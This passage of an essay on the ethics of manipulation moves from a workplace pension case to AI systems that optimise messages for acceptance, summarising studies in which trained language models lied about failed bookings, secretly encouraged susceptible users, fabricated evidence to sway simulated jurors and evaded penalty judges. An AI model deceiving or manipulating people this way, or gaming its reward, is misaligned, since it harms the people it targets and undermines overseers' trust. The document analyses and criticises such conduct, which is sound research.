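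A less direct argument from welfare is stronger. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, objects that manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives with those of outsiders, who often lack information those people have. The company's data on Ruth don't show whether she owes money on a credit card at 20 per cent interest. If she does, her spare euros should probably go towards that debt first. The example assumes that all 600 non-members would gain from joining, but a real personnel department couldn't be sure of that, and it shouldn't assume that low-paid staff who decline a pension are confused. The critic Sarah Skwire made a similar complaint about two economists, who in her view treated poorer people's choices as evidence that someone had manipulated them.

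People who think they know what is best for others are often wrong, which is a decent welfare argument for a general rule against manipulating people for their own good. But this argument can't explain Ruth's complaint when the manager is right about what is good for her. If she learns ten years later how the line worked, she may be glad to have the pension and still object to what he did.

On Noggle's Mistake Account, manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. This at least identifies something bad in the pension case, since Ruth wrongly believes that the offer is closing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that the account does justice to the feeling of violation that manipulated people often report. That doubt seems sound. If the company had sent a clear notice and Ruth had misread it, she would have made the same mistake, with the same result, but nobody would have wronged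 her.

### Autonomy

A more natural complaint is that the manager made a decision that was Ruth's to make. Sunstein's other objection to manipulation is similar. He argues, on what he calls Kantian grounds, that it deprives people of agency, insults their dignity and fails to respect their autonomy.

In an influential 2005 paper, Sarah Buss agrees that we are often obliged not to manipulate one another, but argues that "this has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". Her first reason is that a manipulator doesn't take away anyone's ability to choose, and normally depends on it. The manager needs Ruth to consider the offer and decide to accept, and she does. Buss's second reason is that an autonomous person would not rationally object to every manipulative influence on her life, because much of it is harmless and some of it is valuable. Her main example is courtship, where people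 often behave manipulatively and where, she thinks, love may even require it.

Defenders of autonomy usually answer the first argument by saying that autonomy requires more than the bare ability to choose. Someone with false beliefs about how to get what she wants is less able to get it, so in one good sense she is less autonomous. This is a fair answer when the manipulation sets the target back. It is much weaker in the pension case, because the false belief helps Ruth get what she wants, a secure old age. To object to the €40 line, a defender has to claim that autonomy also includes control over how one decides. Ruth might have wanted to compare the scheme with paying off her car, or to talk it over with her sister at the weekend, and the manager's wording led her to think she had no time. That seems to me a real loss, even though it doesn't make her less able to reach her goals.

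A defender can say that manipulation in courtship is not wrongful when both lovers would welcome it. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the same conduct is fine between lovers and objectionable in a pay office.

Manipulation can also protect a decision that the target has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her so that she doesn't. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, yet it would still have been better if he had found another way. That is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only because it undermines autonomy.

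One reply is to accept the consequence and deny that the friend does anything even slightly wrong. A more appealing reply is that he undermines her autonomy briefly and strengthens it overall, so his act is wrong in one respect but justified on balance. People who think we may never trade some of a person's autonomy for more of it later will reject that reply.

The manager can't rely on the friend's defence. The friend knows what the woman has decided, whereas he knows only that 600 people haven't filled in a form, and people leave forms blank for many reasons. If Ruth had decided in January to join this year, the €40 line helped her keep her resolution. But he sends the same line to a colleague of hers who has thought about it carefully and decided to clear his debts first, and there it works against the decision.

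### Using people for their own benefit

Claudia Mills's talk of levers goes with a Kantian objection that we should reason with a person, whereas a manipulator operates her like a device. Because Kant's picture of rational agency is austere, taking this objection too strictly would rule out any appeal to feeling, and few people want colleagues who communicate only in arguments.

Massimo Renzo states this idea more precisely. In his view, a manipulator uses the target's capacity to act for reasons to serve the manipulator's ends, which is a special way of using someone as a means. Buss's first argument concludes that Ruth remains autonomous because the manager relies on her choosing. For Renzo, that reliance is what makes the act objectionable, because it makes her deliberation part of the manager's plan.

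Renzo argues that this also covers the less obvious pension case, where the manager wants only what is good for Ruth. On his view, someone who manipulates you towards a goal you already have treats your happiness as his end, but does not treat you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. "I am still imposing my end on you", he writes, where the end is that you get what you want.

That sentence is not enough on its own. A manager who sends Ruth an accurate table of contributions also wants her to join, and nobody would say that he imposes that end on her. The difference between the two managers must be that one interferes with her reasoning. Renzo's definition includes this interference because it covers doing the right thing for the wrong reason. The company doubles Ruth's money, which is an excellent reason to join, but she joins on Thursday night because she thinks the offer ends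 on Friday.

Klenk thinks it makes little difference whether an influencer aims to make people choose badly or merely accepts that as a side effect, because the fault lies in how he chose his method. Klenk's example is a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils will pick it and does not aim to make anyone choose badly. The personnel manager could offer a similar defence, that he never wanted Ruth to believe anything false and would have been just as happy if she had joined with a clear head. But he chose his sentence for its results and did not care whether it showed Ruth the real reason to join.

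Fox (2019) argues that care and concern make a paternalist less blameworthy even when the act is an impermissible violation of autonomy. We can therefore think better of the personnel manager than of someone who used the same trick to sell a bad pension, without concluding that the manager was entitled to use it.

### The terms of the relationship

Patricia Greenspan holds that immoral manipulation violates the terms of the relationship between the two people, and that these terms vary with the relationship. This accounts for courtship, where lovers expect some artful behaviour from each other and would miss it if it stopped. Ruth, however, expects the pay office to tell her how her pay works. She would ignore a market trader who shouted "Friday's your last chance!", but she believes her employer because it runs the scheme and knows the rules.

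Greenspan's idea may also explain why manipulation by the weaker party often seems more forgivable. She reports an argument that people in subordinate positions have few other ways to get what they need. If Ruth exaggerates her childcare problems to get out of a Sunday shift, she is manipulating her manager, but most people would judge her less harshly than they would him for exaggerating the shortage.

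The weak point is that the stronger party often sets the terms of the relationship. In a company that has misled its staff for years, nobody expects the pay office to be straightforward, so another misleading notice breaks no expectation. That hardly makes the notice acceptable. The relevant terms must therefore be the ones the relationship ought to have, and to work those out we need some other account of what an employer owes its staff.

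### Is the wrong always something else?

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, argues that manipulation does not have the distinctive wrong that philosophers have been looking for. When manipulation is wrong, she thinks, the wrong is "nothing over and above the wrong of infringing other rights". She supports this with cases in which someone worsens another person's reasoning and, in her view, does nothing wrong. A shop assistant shows a customer the suits first so that the ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking reckless shots. A lawyer picks an expert witness for his charm. If manipulation were wrong because it worsens reasoning, all three would be doing something at least somewhat wrong.

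Gibert can easily condemn the €40 line. In her example, Molly truthfully tells a short man that her friend has only ever dated tall men, so that he will wrongly conclude that the friend isn't interested and go out with Molly instead. Gibert thinks this is wrong because he has a right not to be misled. Ruth presumably has the same right, and it doesn't lapse just because the result is good for her. The earlier reminder, in which the company asked Ruth whether she wanted her children to have to support her, is harder to condemn because it misled nobody. Gibert would have to find some other right that it infringed, perhaps one to do with the company's use of Ruth's family details, or conclude that it was distasteful but wronged no one.

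Parmer objects that Gibert's cases are less innocent than she supposes: judges can exclude evidence that is likely to mislead a jury, referees penalise some gamesmanship, and some people think negotiators should not bluff. Where such tactics are acceptable, conventions may explain why. Conventions also explain why boxers may hit each other, but that doesn't make hitting people acceptable in general. Parmer also thinks it is ad hoc for Gibert to include a right not to be misled but leave out a right against manipulation, since she offers no general theory of which rights people have.

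Renzo defends the kind of explanation that Gibert rejects. According to a summary in the journal Free & Equal (2025), he offers a new version of the claim that manipulation is wrong because it impairs practical reasoning, and he opposes accounts that explain the wrong without a distinctive non-moral feature. His idea of a person's agency working for someone else's ends suggests a possible reply, that using someone's reasoning as an instrument is wrong whether or not any other right is at stake, though merely making her reason badly may be innocent. The shop assistant is still a problem for him, because she too seems to use the customer's reasoning as an instrument. He must either call her conduct at least slightly wrong or show that she interferes less than she appears to.

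Some philosophers take a position between the two. One contributor to the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) agrees with Gibert that bypassing or even damaging someone's reasoning is not always wrong and is part of life in a competitive society. But the contributor argues that some high-pressure selling is wrong even when it isn't deceptive, coercive or harmful, and proposes a separate right to mental integrity to explain why. Consent or an authoritative social convention can permit what this right would otherwise rule out. On this view, the reminder about Ruth's children might wrong her after all.

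Shlomo Cohen takes the most relaxed view of manipulation. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that it is not pro tanto wrong, because no relevant wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that it is pro tanto bad. People constantly use non-rational influence to calm someone's insecurities or get past an awkward moment, often where argument would make things worse, and he thinks human cooperation depends on this "social lubricant". In his view, manipulation seems bad only because we think of the extreme examples.

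Cohen reaches this conclusion partly by counting as manipulation many things that other people would call tact, and it follows less readily on a narrower definition. Even on his own terms, his first argument is compatible with a strong presumption against most of what people complain about as manipulation, since most of it involves deception, exploitation or disrespect. His view also doesn't help the personnel manager, because the €40 line is deceptive and Cohen lists deception among the features that can make manipulation wrong.

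### When an honest message works nearly as well

Suppose the company tries both the misleading line and an honest one: "The company adds €40 this month if you join by Friday; you can also join later". The misleading line gets 200 of the 600 to join, and the honest one gets 180.

If only harm mattered, the manager should send the misleading line, because the honest one leaves 20 people without a pension for now. Sunstein's argument would make him less confident that he knows what is good for them, but it gives him no other reason to be honest. Someone who thinks manipulation is always wrong would forbid the misleading line regardless of the numbers.

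The figures matter most if manipulation is pro tanto wrong. The benefit to weigh against the deception is 20 pensions, not 200, because 180 people would have joined with the honest line. Without the deception, even those 20 might have lost only a few months' contributions, since the reminders are monthly and anyone can join later. It is hard to see how the manager could justify giving a false impression to everyone who misread the line for that gain. If the honest line had persuaded nobody, the benefit would have been 200 pensions, and a reasonable person might think that enough to justify the deception. Gibert could reason in the same way about the right not to be misled, if that right can give way when a great deal is at stake. So could a defender of autonomy who accepts a brief loss for a lasting gain, though he would also want to know which of the 600 had already decided to join.

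For Renzo and Mills, the manager uses Ruth's reasoning as an instrument whether or not he has an honest alternative. If he does have one, he loses his best excuse. Greenspan's approach focuses on what staff may expect from a pay office, which surely includes accurate deadlines, however well inaccurate ones work. Cohen would not object to manipulation as such, and so would probably accept a warm or funny reminder that nudged readers without deceiving them.

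Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea, in *Manipulation in politics and public policy* (2024), propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for how manipulative an influence is. Roughly, the influencer imagines telling the target what he is doing and considers whether it would still work. The company's trial comes close to running this test, because the honest line differs from the misleading one mainly in disclosing that people can join later. With that disclosure, the company still gets about nine in ten of the sign-ups, and the manager would need to explain why getting the remaining tenth should depend on staff not knowing they can join later.

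## What happens when a system optimises messages for behaviour?

In the shift case, the AI system's only goal was to raise acceptances, yet Ruth received messages that played on guilt. Ordinary trial and error can produce that result without any hidden instruction. Companies tested their advertisements and mailings this way long before they had language models.

### How the loop works

The system starts by writing variants of a message. Suppose it drafts three texts about an unfilled Sunday shift. One is an honest text that gives the hours and the pay and adds that it is fine to say no. The other two are the false "Only two places left for Sunday" and the true but guilt-inducing "Your team will be short on Sunday".

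The system sends each text to a random group of staff and counts how many accept. The groups have to be random because, if the guilt message went only to people who usually say yes, a high acceptance rate might reflect their habits rather than the message. If 300 people receive each text, and 60 accept the honest offer, 78 the false-scarcity offer and 87 the guilt offer, the acceptance rates are 20, 26 and 29 per cent. The nine-point gap between the honest and guilt offers is unlikely to be due to chance. The three-point gap between false scarcity and guilt could easily be due to chance, and the company would have to send about 3,500 offers of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

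Next, the system sends more of whichever message is ahead. A crude system ends the trial and sends everyone the winner. A bandit algorithm sends most people the leading message but keeps trying the others occasionally, in case the early lead was luck.

Finally, the system personalises its messages with a contextual bandit, which also uses what the operator knows about each recipient, such as her age, usual hours and past replies. Suppose that a third of the carers accept 45 per cent of guilt offers and everyone else accepts 21 per cent, so the overall rate is still 29 per cent. If each of the other two messages has the same acceptance rate in both groups, acceptance is highest when the system sends guilt to the first group and false scarcity to the second. Acceptance then rises to about 32 per cent, and the system sends the honest message only as an occasional test.

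The prediction about any one person may be poor. If Ruth has accepted three of five offers that used guilt and one of five honest ones, the difference could easily be chance, so the system will rely heavily on the records of carers who resemble her. It can raise the company's acceptance rate even if it misjudges Ruth.

Researchers have already combined bandits with language models. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a bandit picks the type of message and a language model writes it. These messages were accepted more often than those from a bandit choosing among fixed templates, but not clearly more often than those from a language model alone. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and Islambouli, 2026) compared five ways of sending daily messages about exercise to 54 people over four weeks. The language models that chose techniques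 freely relied heavily on a single one, while the bandits kept varying theirs. The agent in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026) writes messages about saving electricity and hot water, and updates them using each person's profile and earlier responses. Its designers tested it for five weeks on 233 university residents in Beijing.

An operator can also feed the results back into the model's training. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for advertisements. Meta's researchers collected past advertisements that differed only in their wording, and marked whichever version got more clicks as the better one. They used these pairs to train one model to predict which texts would attract clicks, then trained another, AdLlama, to write texts that the first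 model scored highly. They tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 with about 35,000 advertisers, who still chose which suggestions to run. Advertisers with AdLlama got a click rate 6.7 per cent higher than those with a model that only imitated good advertisements. Clicks stood in for purchases, which are rarer and so give a noisier signal. The researchers also had to subtract points for length, because the model tended to write too much.

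### What an acceptance rate leaves out

The penalty for length was easy to add because anyone can count words. The care company has a harder problem because its log records each reply only as a yes or a no. A carer who takes the Sunday shift because she needs the money counts as one yes, and so does a carer who takes it because she believes the last places are going. Most accounts of manipulation would treat these two cases very differently because of what each carer believed and what she would have done if she had known the facts, but the log records neither.

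Optimising messages for behaviour does not bias the system towards lying, because it would send the honest message if that got the most acceptances. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, examined which of 42 tactics were associated with the largest changes of mind in simulated criminal trials. Misrepresentation and false information were among the strongest, but logical appeals were also associated with larger changes. A reward based only on changing minds does not favour logical appeals over deception.

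Tricks can keep working in the long run even if people resent them, because the resentment usually comes, if at all, after the system has already counted the acceptance as a success.

### Putting a price on regret

The obvious repair is to measure the resentment as well. Suppose the company asks carers, a week after the shift, whether they regret accepting. Among everyone who received the honest offer, 2 per cent accepted and later regretted it. The figure is 10 per cent for false scarcity and 15 per cent for guilt. So more than half of the people who said yes to a guilt offer wished they hadn't, compared with one in ten of those who said yes to the honest one. The company then scores each message as follows:

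score = acceptance − λ × regret

Here λ (lambda) is the weight the company gives to regret. When λ = 0 the company ignores regret, and when λ = 1 a regretted acceptance is worth nothing to it.

| λ | Honest | False scarcity | Guilt | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 26 | 29 | Guilt |
| 0.5 | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | Guilt |
| 0.7 | 18.6 | 19 | 18.5 | False scarcity |
| 0.8 | 18.4 | 18 | 17 | Honest |
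| 1 | 18 | 16 | 14 | Honest |

Guilt gets 3 points more acceptance than false scarcity and 5 points more regret, so their scores are equal when 5λ = 3, or λ = 0.6. False scarcity gets 6 points more acceptance than the honest message and 8 points more regret, so their scores are equal when 8λ = 6, or λ = 0.75. Guilt therefore scores highest below 0.6, false scarcity scores highest between 0.6 and 0.75, and the honest message scores highest only above 0.75.

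A mild penalty may only replace one manipulative tactic with another. If a manager starts with no penalty and then sets λ at 0.7 after hearing complaints about guilt trips, the guilt messages stop and regret falls from 15 to 10 per cent. But the staff now receive a lie instead of an uncomfortable truth, and on most definitions the lie is the clearer case of manipulation.

How often this would happen depends on the figures, which are invented. If 13 per cent regretted the false-scarcity offers, the system would switch directly from the guilt message to the honest one at a λ of about 0.69. A penalty moves the system to whichever message then scores best, and the manager can't assume that this will be the honest one.

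A heavier penalty helps only if the survey detects the deception, so it can favour deceptions that people don't notice. If no carer discovers that there were plenty of shifts left, regret over the false-scarcity offer might be 2 per cent, the same as for the honest offer. False scarcity would then score 6 points higher than honesty, however large λ was.

The company could instead ban false statements, however well they score. This is better than deducting points for them, but someone or something has to recognise the false statements, and the system will still optimise the remaining messages for acceptance.

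### What models learn when they are trained to please or to win

Experiments on language models have produced this kind of substitution. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a small model that Meta had trained to behave safely and trained it further on approval from simulated users. In some conversations, the model tried to book a ticket but its booking tool returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

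Personalisation made the harm harder to detect. In another set of conversations, resembling therapy, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Only 2 per cent of users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in. The model learned to recognise those users from their background and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not change.

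All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when such users exist, but not how common they are.

Later work optimised for commercial and political success instead of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models on the reactions of simulated customers, voters and social media users. One of them, a Llama model, wrote sales pitches that beat its untrained version's about 56 per cent of the time, both with the simulated customers and in a separate test with people. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent, a relative rise of 14 per cent but an absolute rise of about one pitch in 300. When the models wrote posts about news events, the other model's disinformation rate nearly tripled, from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent,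 while the Llama model's rate fell. Optimisation can evidently make a model more deceptive, but it does not always do so.

Wei and colleagues' simulated trials come closest to the λ calculation. Their models played the prosecutor in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court, and earned reward for moving a simulated juror towards conviction. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count the claims the models invented. Against a stubborn juror, the models fabricated about one claim per case before training and more than six afterwards.

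Explaining to the models which tactics were acceptable had little lasting effect. Their written reasoning showed that they could identify the prohibited tactics, but they used them anyway. The researchers then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every prohibited tactic that a judging model detected. This cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but most of the reduction came from coercive tactics, such as threats and demands that the juror change his mind. Distortive tactics, such as misrepresentation, were harder to remove, presumably because pressure is easier to spot in a transcript than a slanted account of the evidence. The models also gained much less persuasive power with the penalty. The best compromise combined the penalty with clear guidance and examples of honest persuasion written by a stronger model.

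The models were small and the juror was simulated, so the exact figures are a poor guide to the systems that companies now buy. The uneven effect of the penalty is more likely to carry over, because any judge will detect some tactics more reliably than others.

### Do manipulative tactics work on people?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about money or personal conflicts and had them talk to one of three AI agents. A neutral agent tried to help them. A manipulative agent had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option. A third agent had the same kind of goal and a set of established psychological tactics. In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases after talking to either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent they did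 so in 28 per cent, although the paper's abstract gives 36. In the decisions about personal conflicts, the figures were about 42 and 13 per cent.

The participants had nothing at stake, and the experiment had no comparison group that decided without an AI agent. The most useful finding is that giving the agent a list of psychological tactics made hardly any difference to how many people chose badly. Banning those tactics would therefore have done little for these participants.

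In a much larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant considered a question about public policy, investment or food supplements. Some talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had the covert goal but instructions not to deceive. The rest read cards with one-sided arguments. Afterwards, participants could back their views with part of what they believed was a real bonus.

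The researchers separately measured how often the model used the tactics and whether people changed their minds. In the policy conversations, 30.3 per cent of replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics when the model was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 per cent when it was given only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they won over in these conversations. On investments and supplements, the instructions to manipulate helped on some measures and made no difference on others.

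The 8.8 per cent figure is relevant to the shift case because the care company also gave its system a goal and no instruction to manipulate. If a model in that position includes guilt or fear in even a small share of its drafts, the optimisation loop can select those drafts.

Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success in the policy conversations, which is a reason to doubt that guilt would win the company's trial. The evidence is thin, because the researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons they made. The causation may also run the other way, if the model turned to guilt when people were already resisting. Even if guilt doesn't work in general, a system that optimises will try it along with other appeals and can keep using it on the people who respond.

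Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, also found a gap between tactics and effects. They had 1,035 people ask an AI model for everyday advice, most of them using a version with a hidden incentive. They then scored the conversations with existing automated methods for detecting manipulation, and the scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. A company that scans its messages for manipulative wording will therefore learn something about how it treats its staff, but very little about how strongly the messages affect them.

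Telling people how a model is trying to influence them seems to protect them much more than telling them only that AI wrote the message. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Some of them saw live labels that named the model's tactics and its hidden incentive, and their beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the objective than those of people who saw no labels. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which notes saying only that AI wrote a message did not make it any less persuasive. To get the stronger protection, Ruth would need to read something like "we chose this sentence because it has worked on you before".

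### Long arguments and passing remarks

Hackenburg and colleagues also provide the best evidence of how persuasive AI can be when it argues openly. Across 18,978 text conversations, they compared AI systems with members of the public, champion debaters and professional canvassers. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI moved people's agreement with a policy 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In a donation test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

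Little of this looks like trickery. The fundraising model had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. AI's advantage seems to come from quantity, since it wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. But the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. Rewarding a system for persuasion would therefore reinforce making more claims but do little to reinforce checking them.

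Covert steering had a much smaller effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks this moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

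One reason is that participants seldom received the covert arguments. Although the researchers added news stories and conversation starters to create openings, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw the subject mentioned. But those who did receive the covert arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, so this explains only a small part of the gap. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. Because the covert group read so much less argument, the experiment can't show how much hiding it mattered. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it.

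### From volunteers to employees

Most participants in these experiments were paid volunteers talking to a stranger or a chatbot. Employees differ from them in ways that make some findings more worrying and others less so.

The weak effect of covert steering in Velez and colleagues' study gives little reason to think Ruth is protected. Their chatbot had to wait for a suitable moment to mention basic income, but the care company can send an offer whenever it likes, and every offer is about what the company wants. Users who found the chatbot biased could also plan to stop using it, but Ruth can't easily leave the company's system.

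The strong result for open persuasion, however, does not apply well to a one-line text message. If AI's advantage comes from making more arguments, a single AI-written shift offer is probably about as persuasive as one from a competent manager. The company gains by testing thousands of offers and sending each person the one they are most likely to accept, though even that gain may be modest. Akbulut and colleagues describe earlier research on personalisation as conflicting, with some studies finding a clear benefit and others a small one. A scheduling agent that phones carers and answers their objections would be closer to the conversations in which AI did best.

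Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect on people's attitudes had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later. This is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise, but Ruth can accept a shift in a moment, and she will have worked the Sunday by the time the effect wears off. With the pension, the effect could last for decades, because she stays in the scheme unless she acts to leave it.

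None of the experiments measured the pressure people feel when a message comes from their employer. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, and the people who send Ruth's offers also control her hours. She might accept because she is worried about next month's rota, whatever the message said. Or she might trust her employer less than she would trust a stranger, and stop believing the messages about short-handed colleagues after twenty of them. Her acceptance rate for messages that appeal to guilt would then fall, and the system would start sending her a different kind.

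The findings about the measure carry over most safely, because they don't depend on who the recipients are. A yes obtained by a false claim counts the same from a care assistant as from a survey volunteer. A company already running the loop could find out how large the effect on staff is by sending only honest offers to a random group of carers and comparing their acceptances, regrets and resignations with everyone else's.

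## Can a system manipulate if nobody intended it to?

Two months into the shift case, most of the offers Ruth receives play on guilt, and nobody at the company chose them. If a rota manager at a rival care home sent one of his carers the same sentence at the same hour because he knew that she felt guilty easily, most people would say that he was manipulating her. It is harder to say who, if anyone, is manipulating Ruth.

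Some writers would answer that nobody manipulates anyone in this case. Cardiff University's blog post *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* names Sher, Spencer and Noggle among those who emphasise intention, because it separates purposeful influence from accidental influence. On the view the post attributes to Noggle, a manipulator intends the victim to make a mistake. Ruth's managers don't intend that, and would be content if every carer accepted with a clear head.

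An awkward consequence of this answer is that the rival manager could stop manipulating his staff by buying the software, even if they went on receiving the same sentence at the same hour. A defender can reply that the company still does something wrong, but that the wrong isn't manipulation, much as Noggle says of the sincere racist. That may satisfy a moral critic, but it is less useful to anyone who has to apply a rule against manipulation. The EU AI Act avoids this problem by covering a system's effects as well as its objectives.

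### Doing without intention

The simplest alternative is that manipulation needs no intention at all. Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson explore this idea in a 2022 chapter, *Manipulative Machines*. In a related Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they describe a case that poses a problem for it. Another person triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a past relationship. The influence bypasses his rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. Bypassing someone's reason therefore can't be enough for manipulation, or a stranger who happened to remind Daniel of his ex would count as a manipulator.

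The four philosophers think they can repair the intention-free view, but other writers describe their position differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them as suggesting that machines manipulate in a looser sense than people do. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, find two proposals in the chapter. One is to talk as if machines manipulated us, even if they don't literally do so. The other is to ask what purpose the concept of manipulation serves and then change it so that machines can manipulate in the full sense. Sven Nyholm prefers to say that technologies exert "manipulation-like" influence.

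These are reasonable proposals about terminology, but Ruth would want to know whether the objection to the rival manager also applies to her employer's software. The new term "manipulation-like" adds little if such influence is just as objectionable as manipulation. If it is less objectionable, someone has to explain which part of the objection no longer applies.

Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* suggests a way to tell Ruth's case from Daniel's. According to this post, manipulation is never an accident, but it doesn't always need a person's intention behind it. When someone shouts "Hold the door!", the shout is no accident, because the aim of getting somebody to hold the door explains it. A function can explain an influence in the same way when no person has the aim. Ruth's message has such a function, since the system keeps sending it only while it brings in acceptances, whereas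 the stranger has no function of making Daniel want a drink. But a fire alarm also has the function of changing what people do, and nobody thinks that it manipulates them, so manipulation must also involve something wrong with how the influence works.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022), Klenk separates being manipulated from manipulating, and holds that an injustice explains why a manipulated person behaves as she does. Injustices need not involve anyone's intentions, so technology can manipulate people without having intentions itself. Ruth could then be a victim of manipulation even if no one is a manipulator. But we have to know what counts as unjust before we can apply this account. It may be unfair for an employer to search a carer's past replies for the appeal she finds hardest to refuse, but the company and its critics would mostly be arguing about whether it is.

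### Recklessness and unwitting manipulation

Marcia Baron still thinks manipulation requires intention, but her requirement is much weaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and shows "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". He need not intend to mislead or upset anyone, or even be aware of his aim.

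Baron's description fits Ruth's managers fairly well. They want carers to accept more shifts, and they left an unsupervised process to work out how to achieve that. They may never have thought about Ruth in particular, but a fraudster who emails a million strangers also intends to deceive them without thinking about each one.

In criminal law, a reckless person knows that he is taking an unjustified risk, and a negligent person fails to notice a risk that he should have noticed. If Baron means recklessness in this legal sense, her condition applies to the managers only if they realised that the system might end up using something like guilt. If they never thought of this, they were at most negligent.

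Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives she feels pay her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, yet her gifts look very much like an attempt to do so. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious plan can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives, but will find it harder to explain why small children often seem manipulative before they are capable of complicated intentions.

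Manne's example of Joan supports the view that a manipulator can lack a conscious plan, but not that manipulation can happen without a mind. Joan wants attention and resents not getting it, so her gifts can express a motive without her noticing. A program that counts acceptances has no buried resentment. Joan is a better model for a manager who avoids reading the messages because he half suspects what he would find.

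The company may be no less blameworthy than the rival manager, who used guilt on purpose. The Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, ranks purpose as the most culpable state of mind, followed by knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Gregory Antill challenges this ranking in *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing*, arguing that for many crimes, particularly homicide, a person who does harm on purpose but reluctantly may show more concern for the victim than a callous person who is merely reckless or negligent.

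The point also holds for much smaller wrongs. Suppose a manager writes Ruth a guilt-laden text because two residents will otherwise have nobody to help them out of bed, and he feels bad about sending it. He has at least considered what he is asking of her, whereas a director whose system sends forty such texts a night may never have done so.

### Indifference and the problem of advertising

Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* (2022) defines manipulation by this lack of concern. A manipulator aims to get a person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals to the person any reasons they have for doing so. The manipulator doesn't have to want the person to make a mistake. Elsewhere Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

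To apply the definition, we can ask whether the influencer would have used the same method even if it had revealed no reasons to the target. Klenk gives the example of notifications from Headspace, a meditation app. The notifications are not manipulative if the designers chose them because they help users see why a moment of meditation would be worthwhile, but they are manipulative if the designers would have chosen any notification that increased use of the app.

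A system that optimises only for acceptance fails this test, because giving the carer a reason affects which message it sends only by changing the score. Suppose a plain offer stating the hours and the pay wins the trial. It gives Ruth the facts she needs, but the system would have sent a useless or misleading message if that had scored better. On Klenk's definition, the company therefore manipulates her even though the text is honest.

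Ordinary advertising raises the same difficulty. A baker puts a photograph of a glossy loaf in his window because it brings people in. He has never wondered whether it shows them a reason to buy bread, so by Klenk's definition he manipulates his customers. Klenk accepts that a great many commercial dealings will count as manipulative, but replies that manipulation, as he defines it, is not bad in itself.

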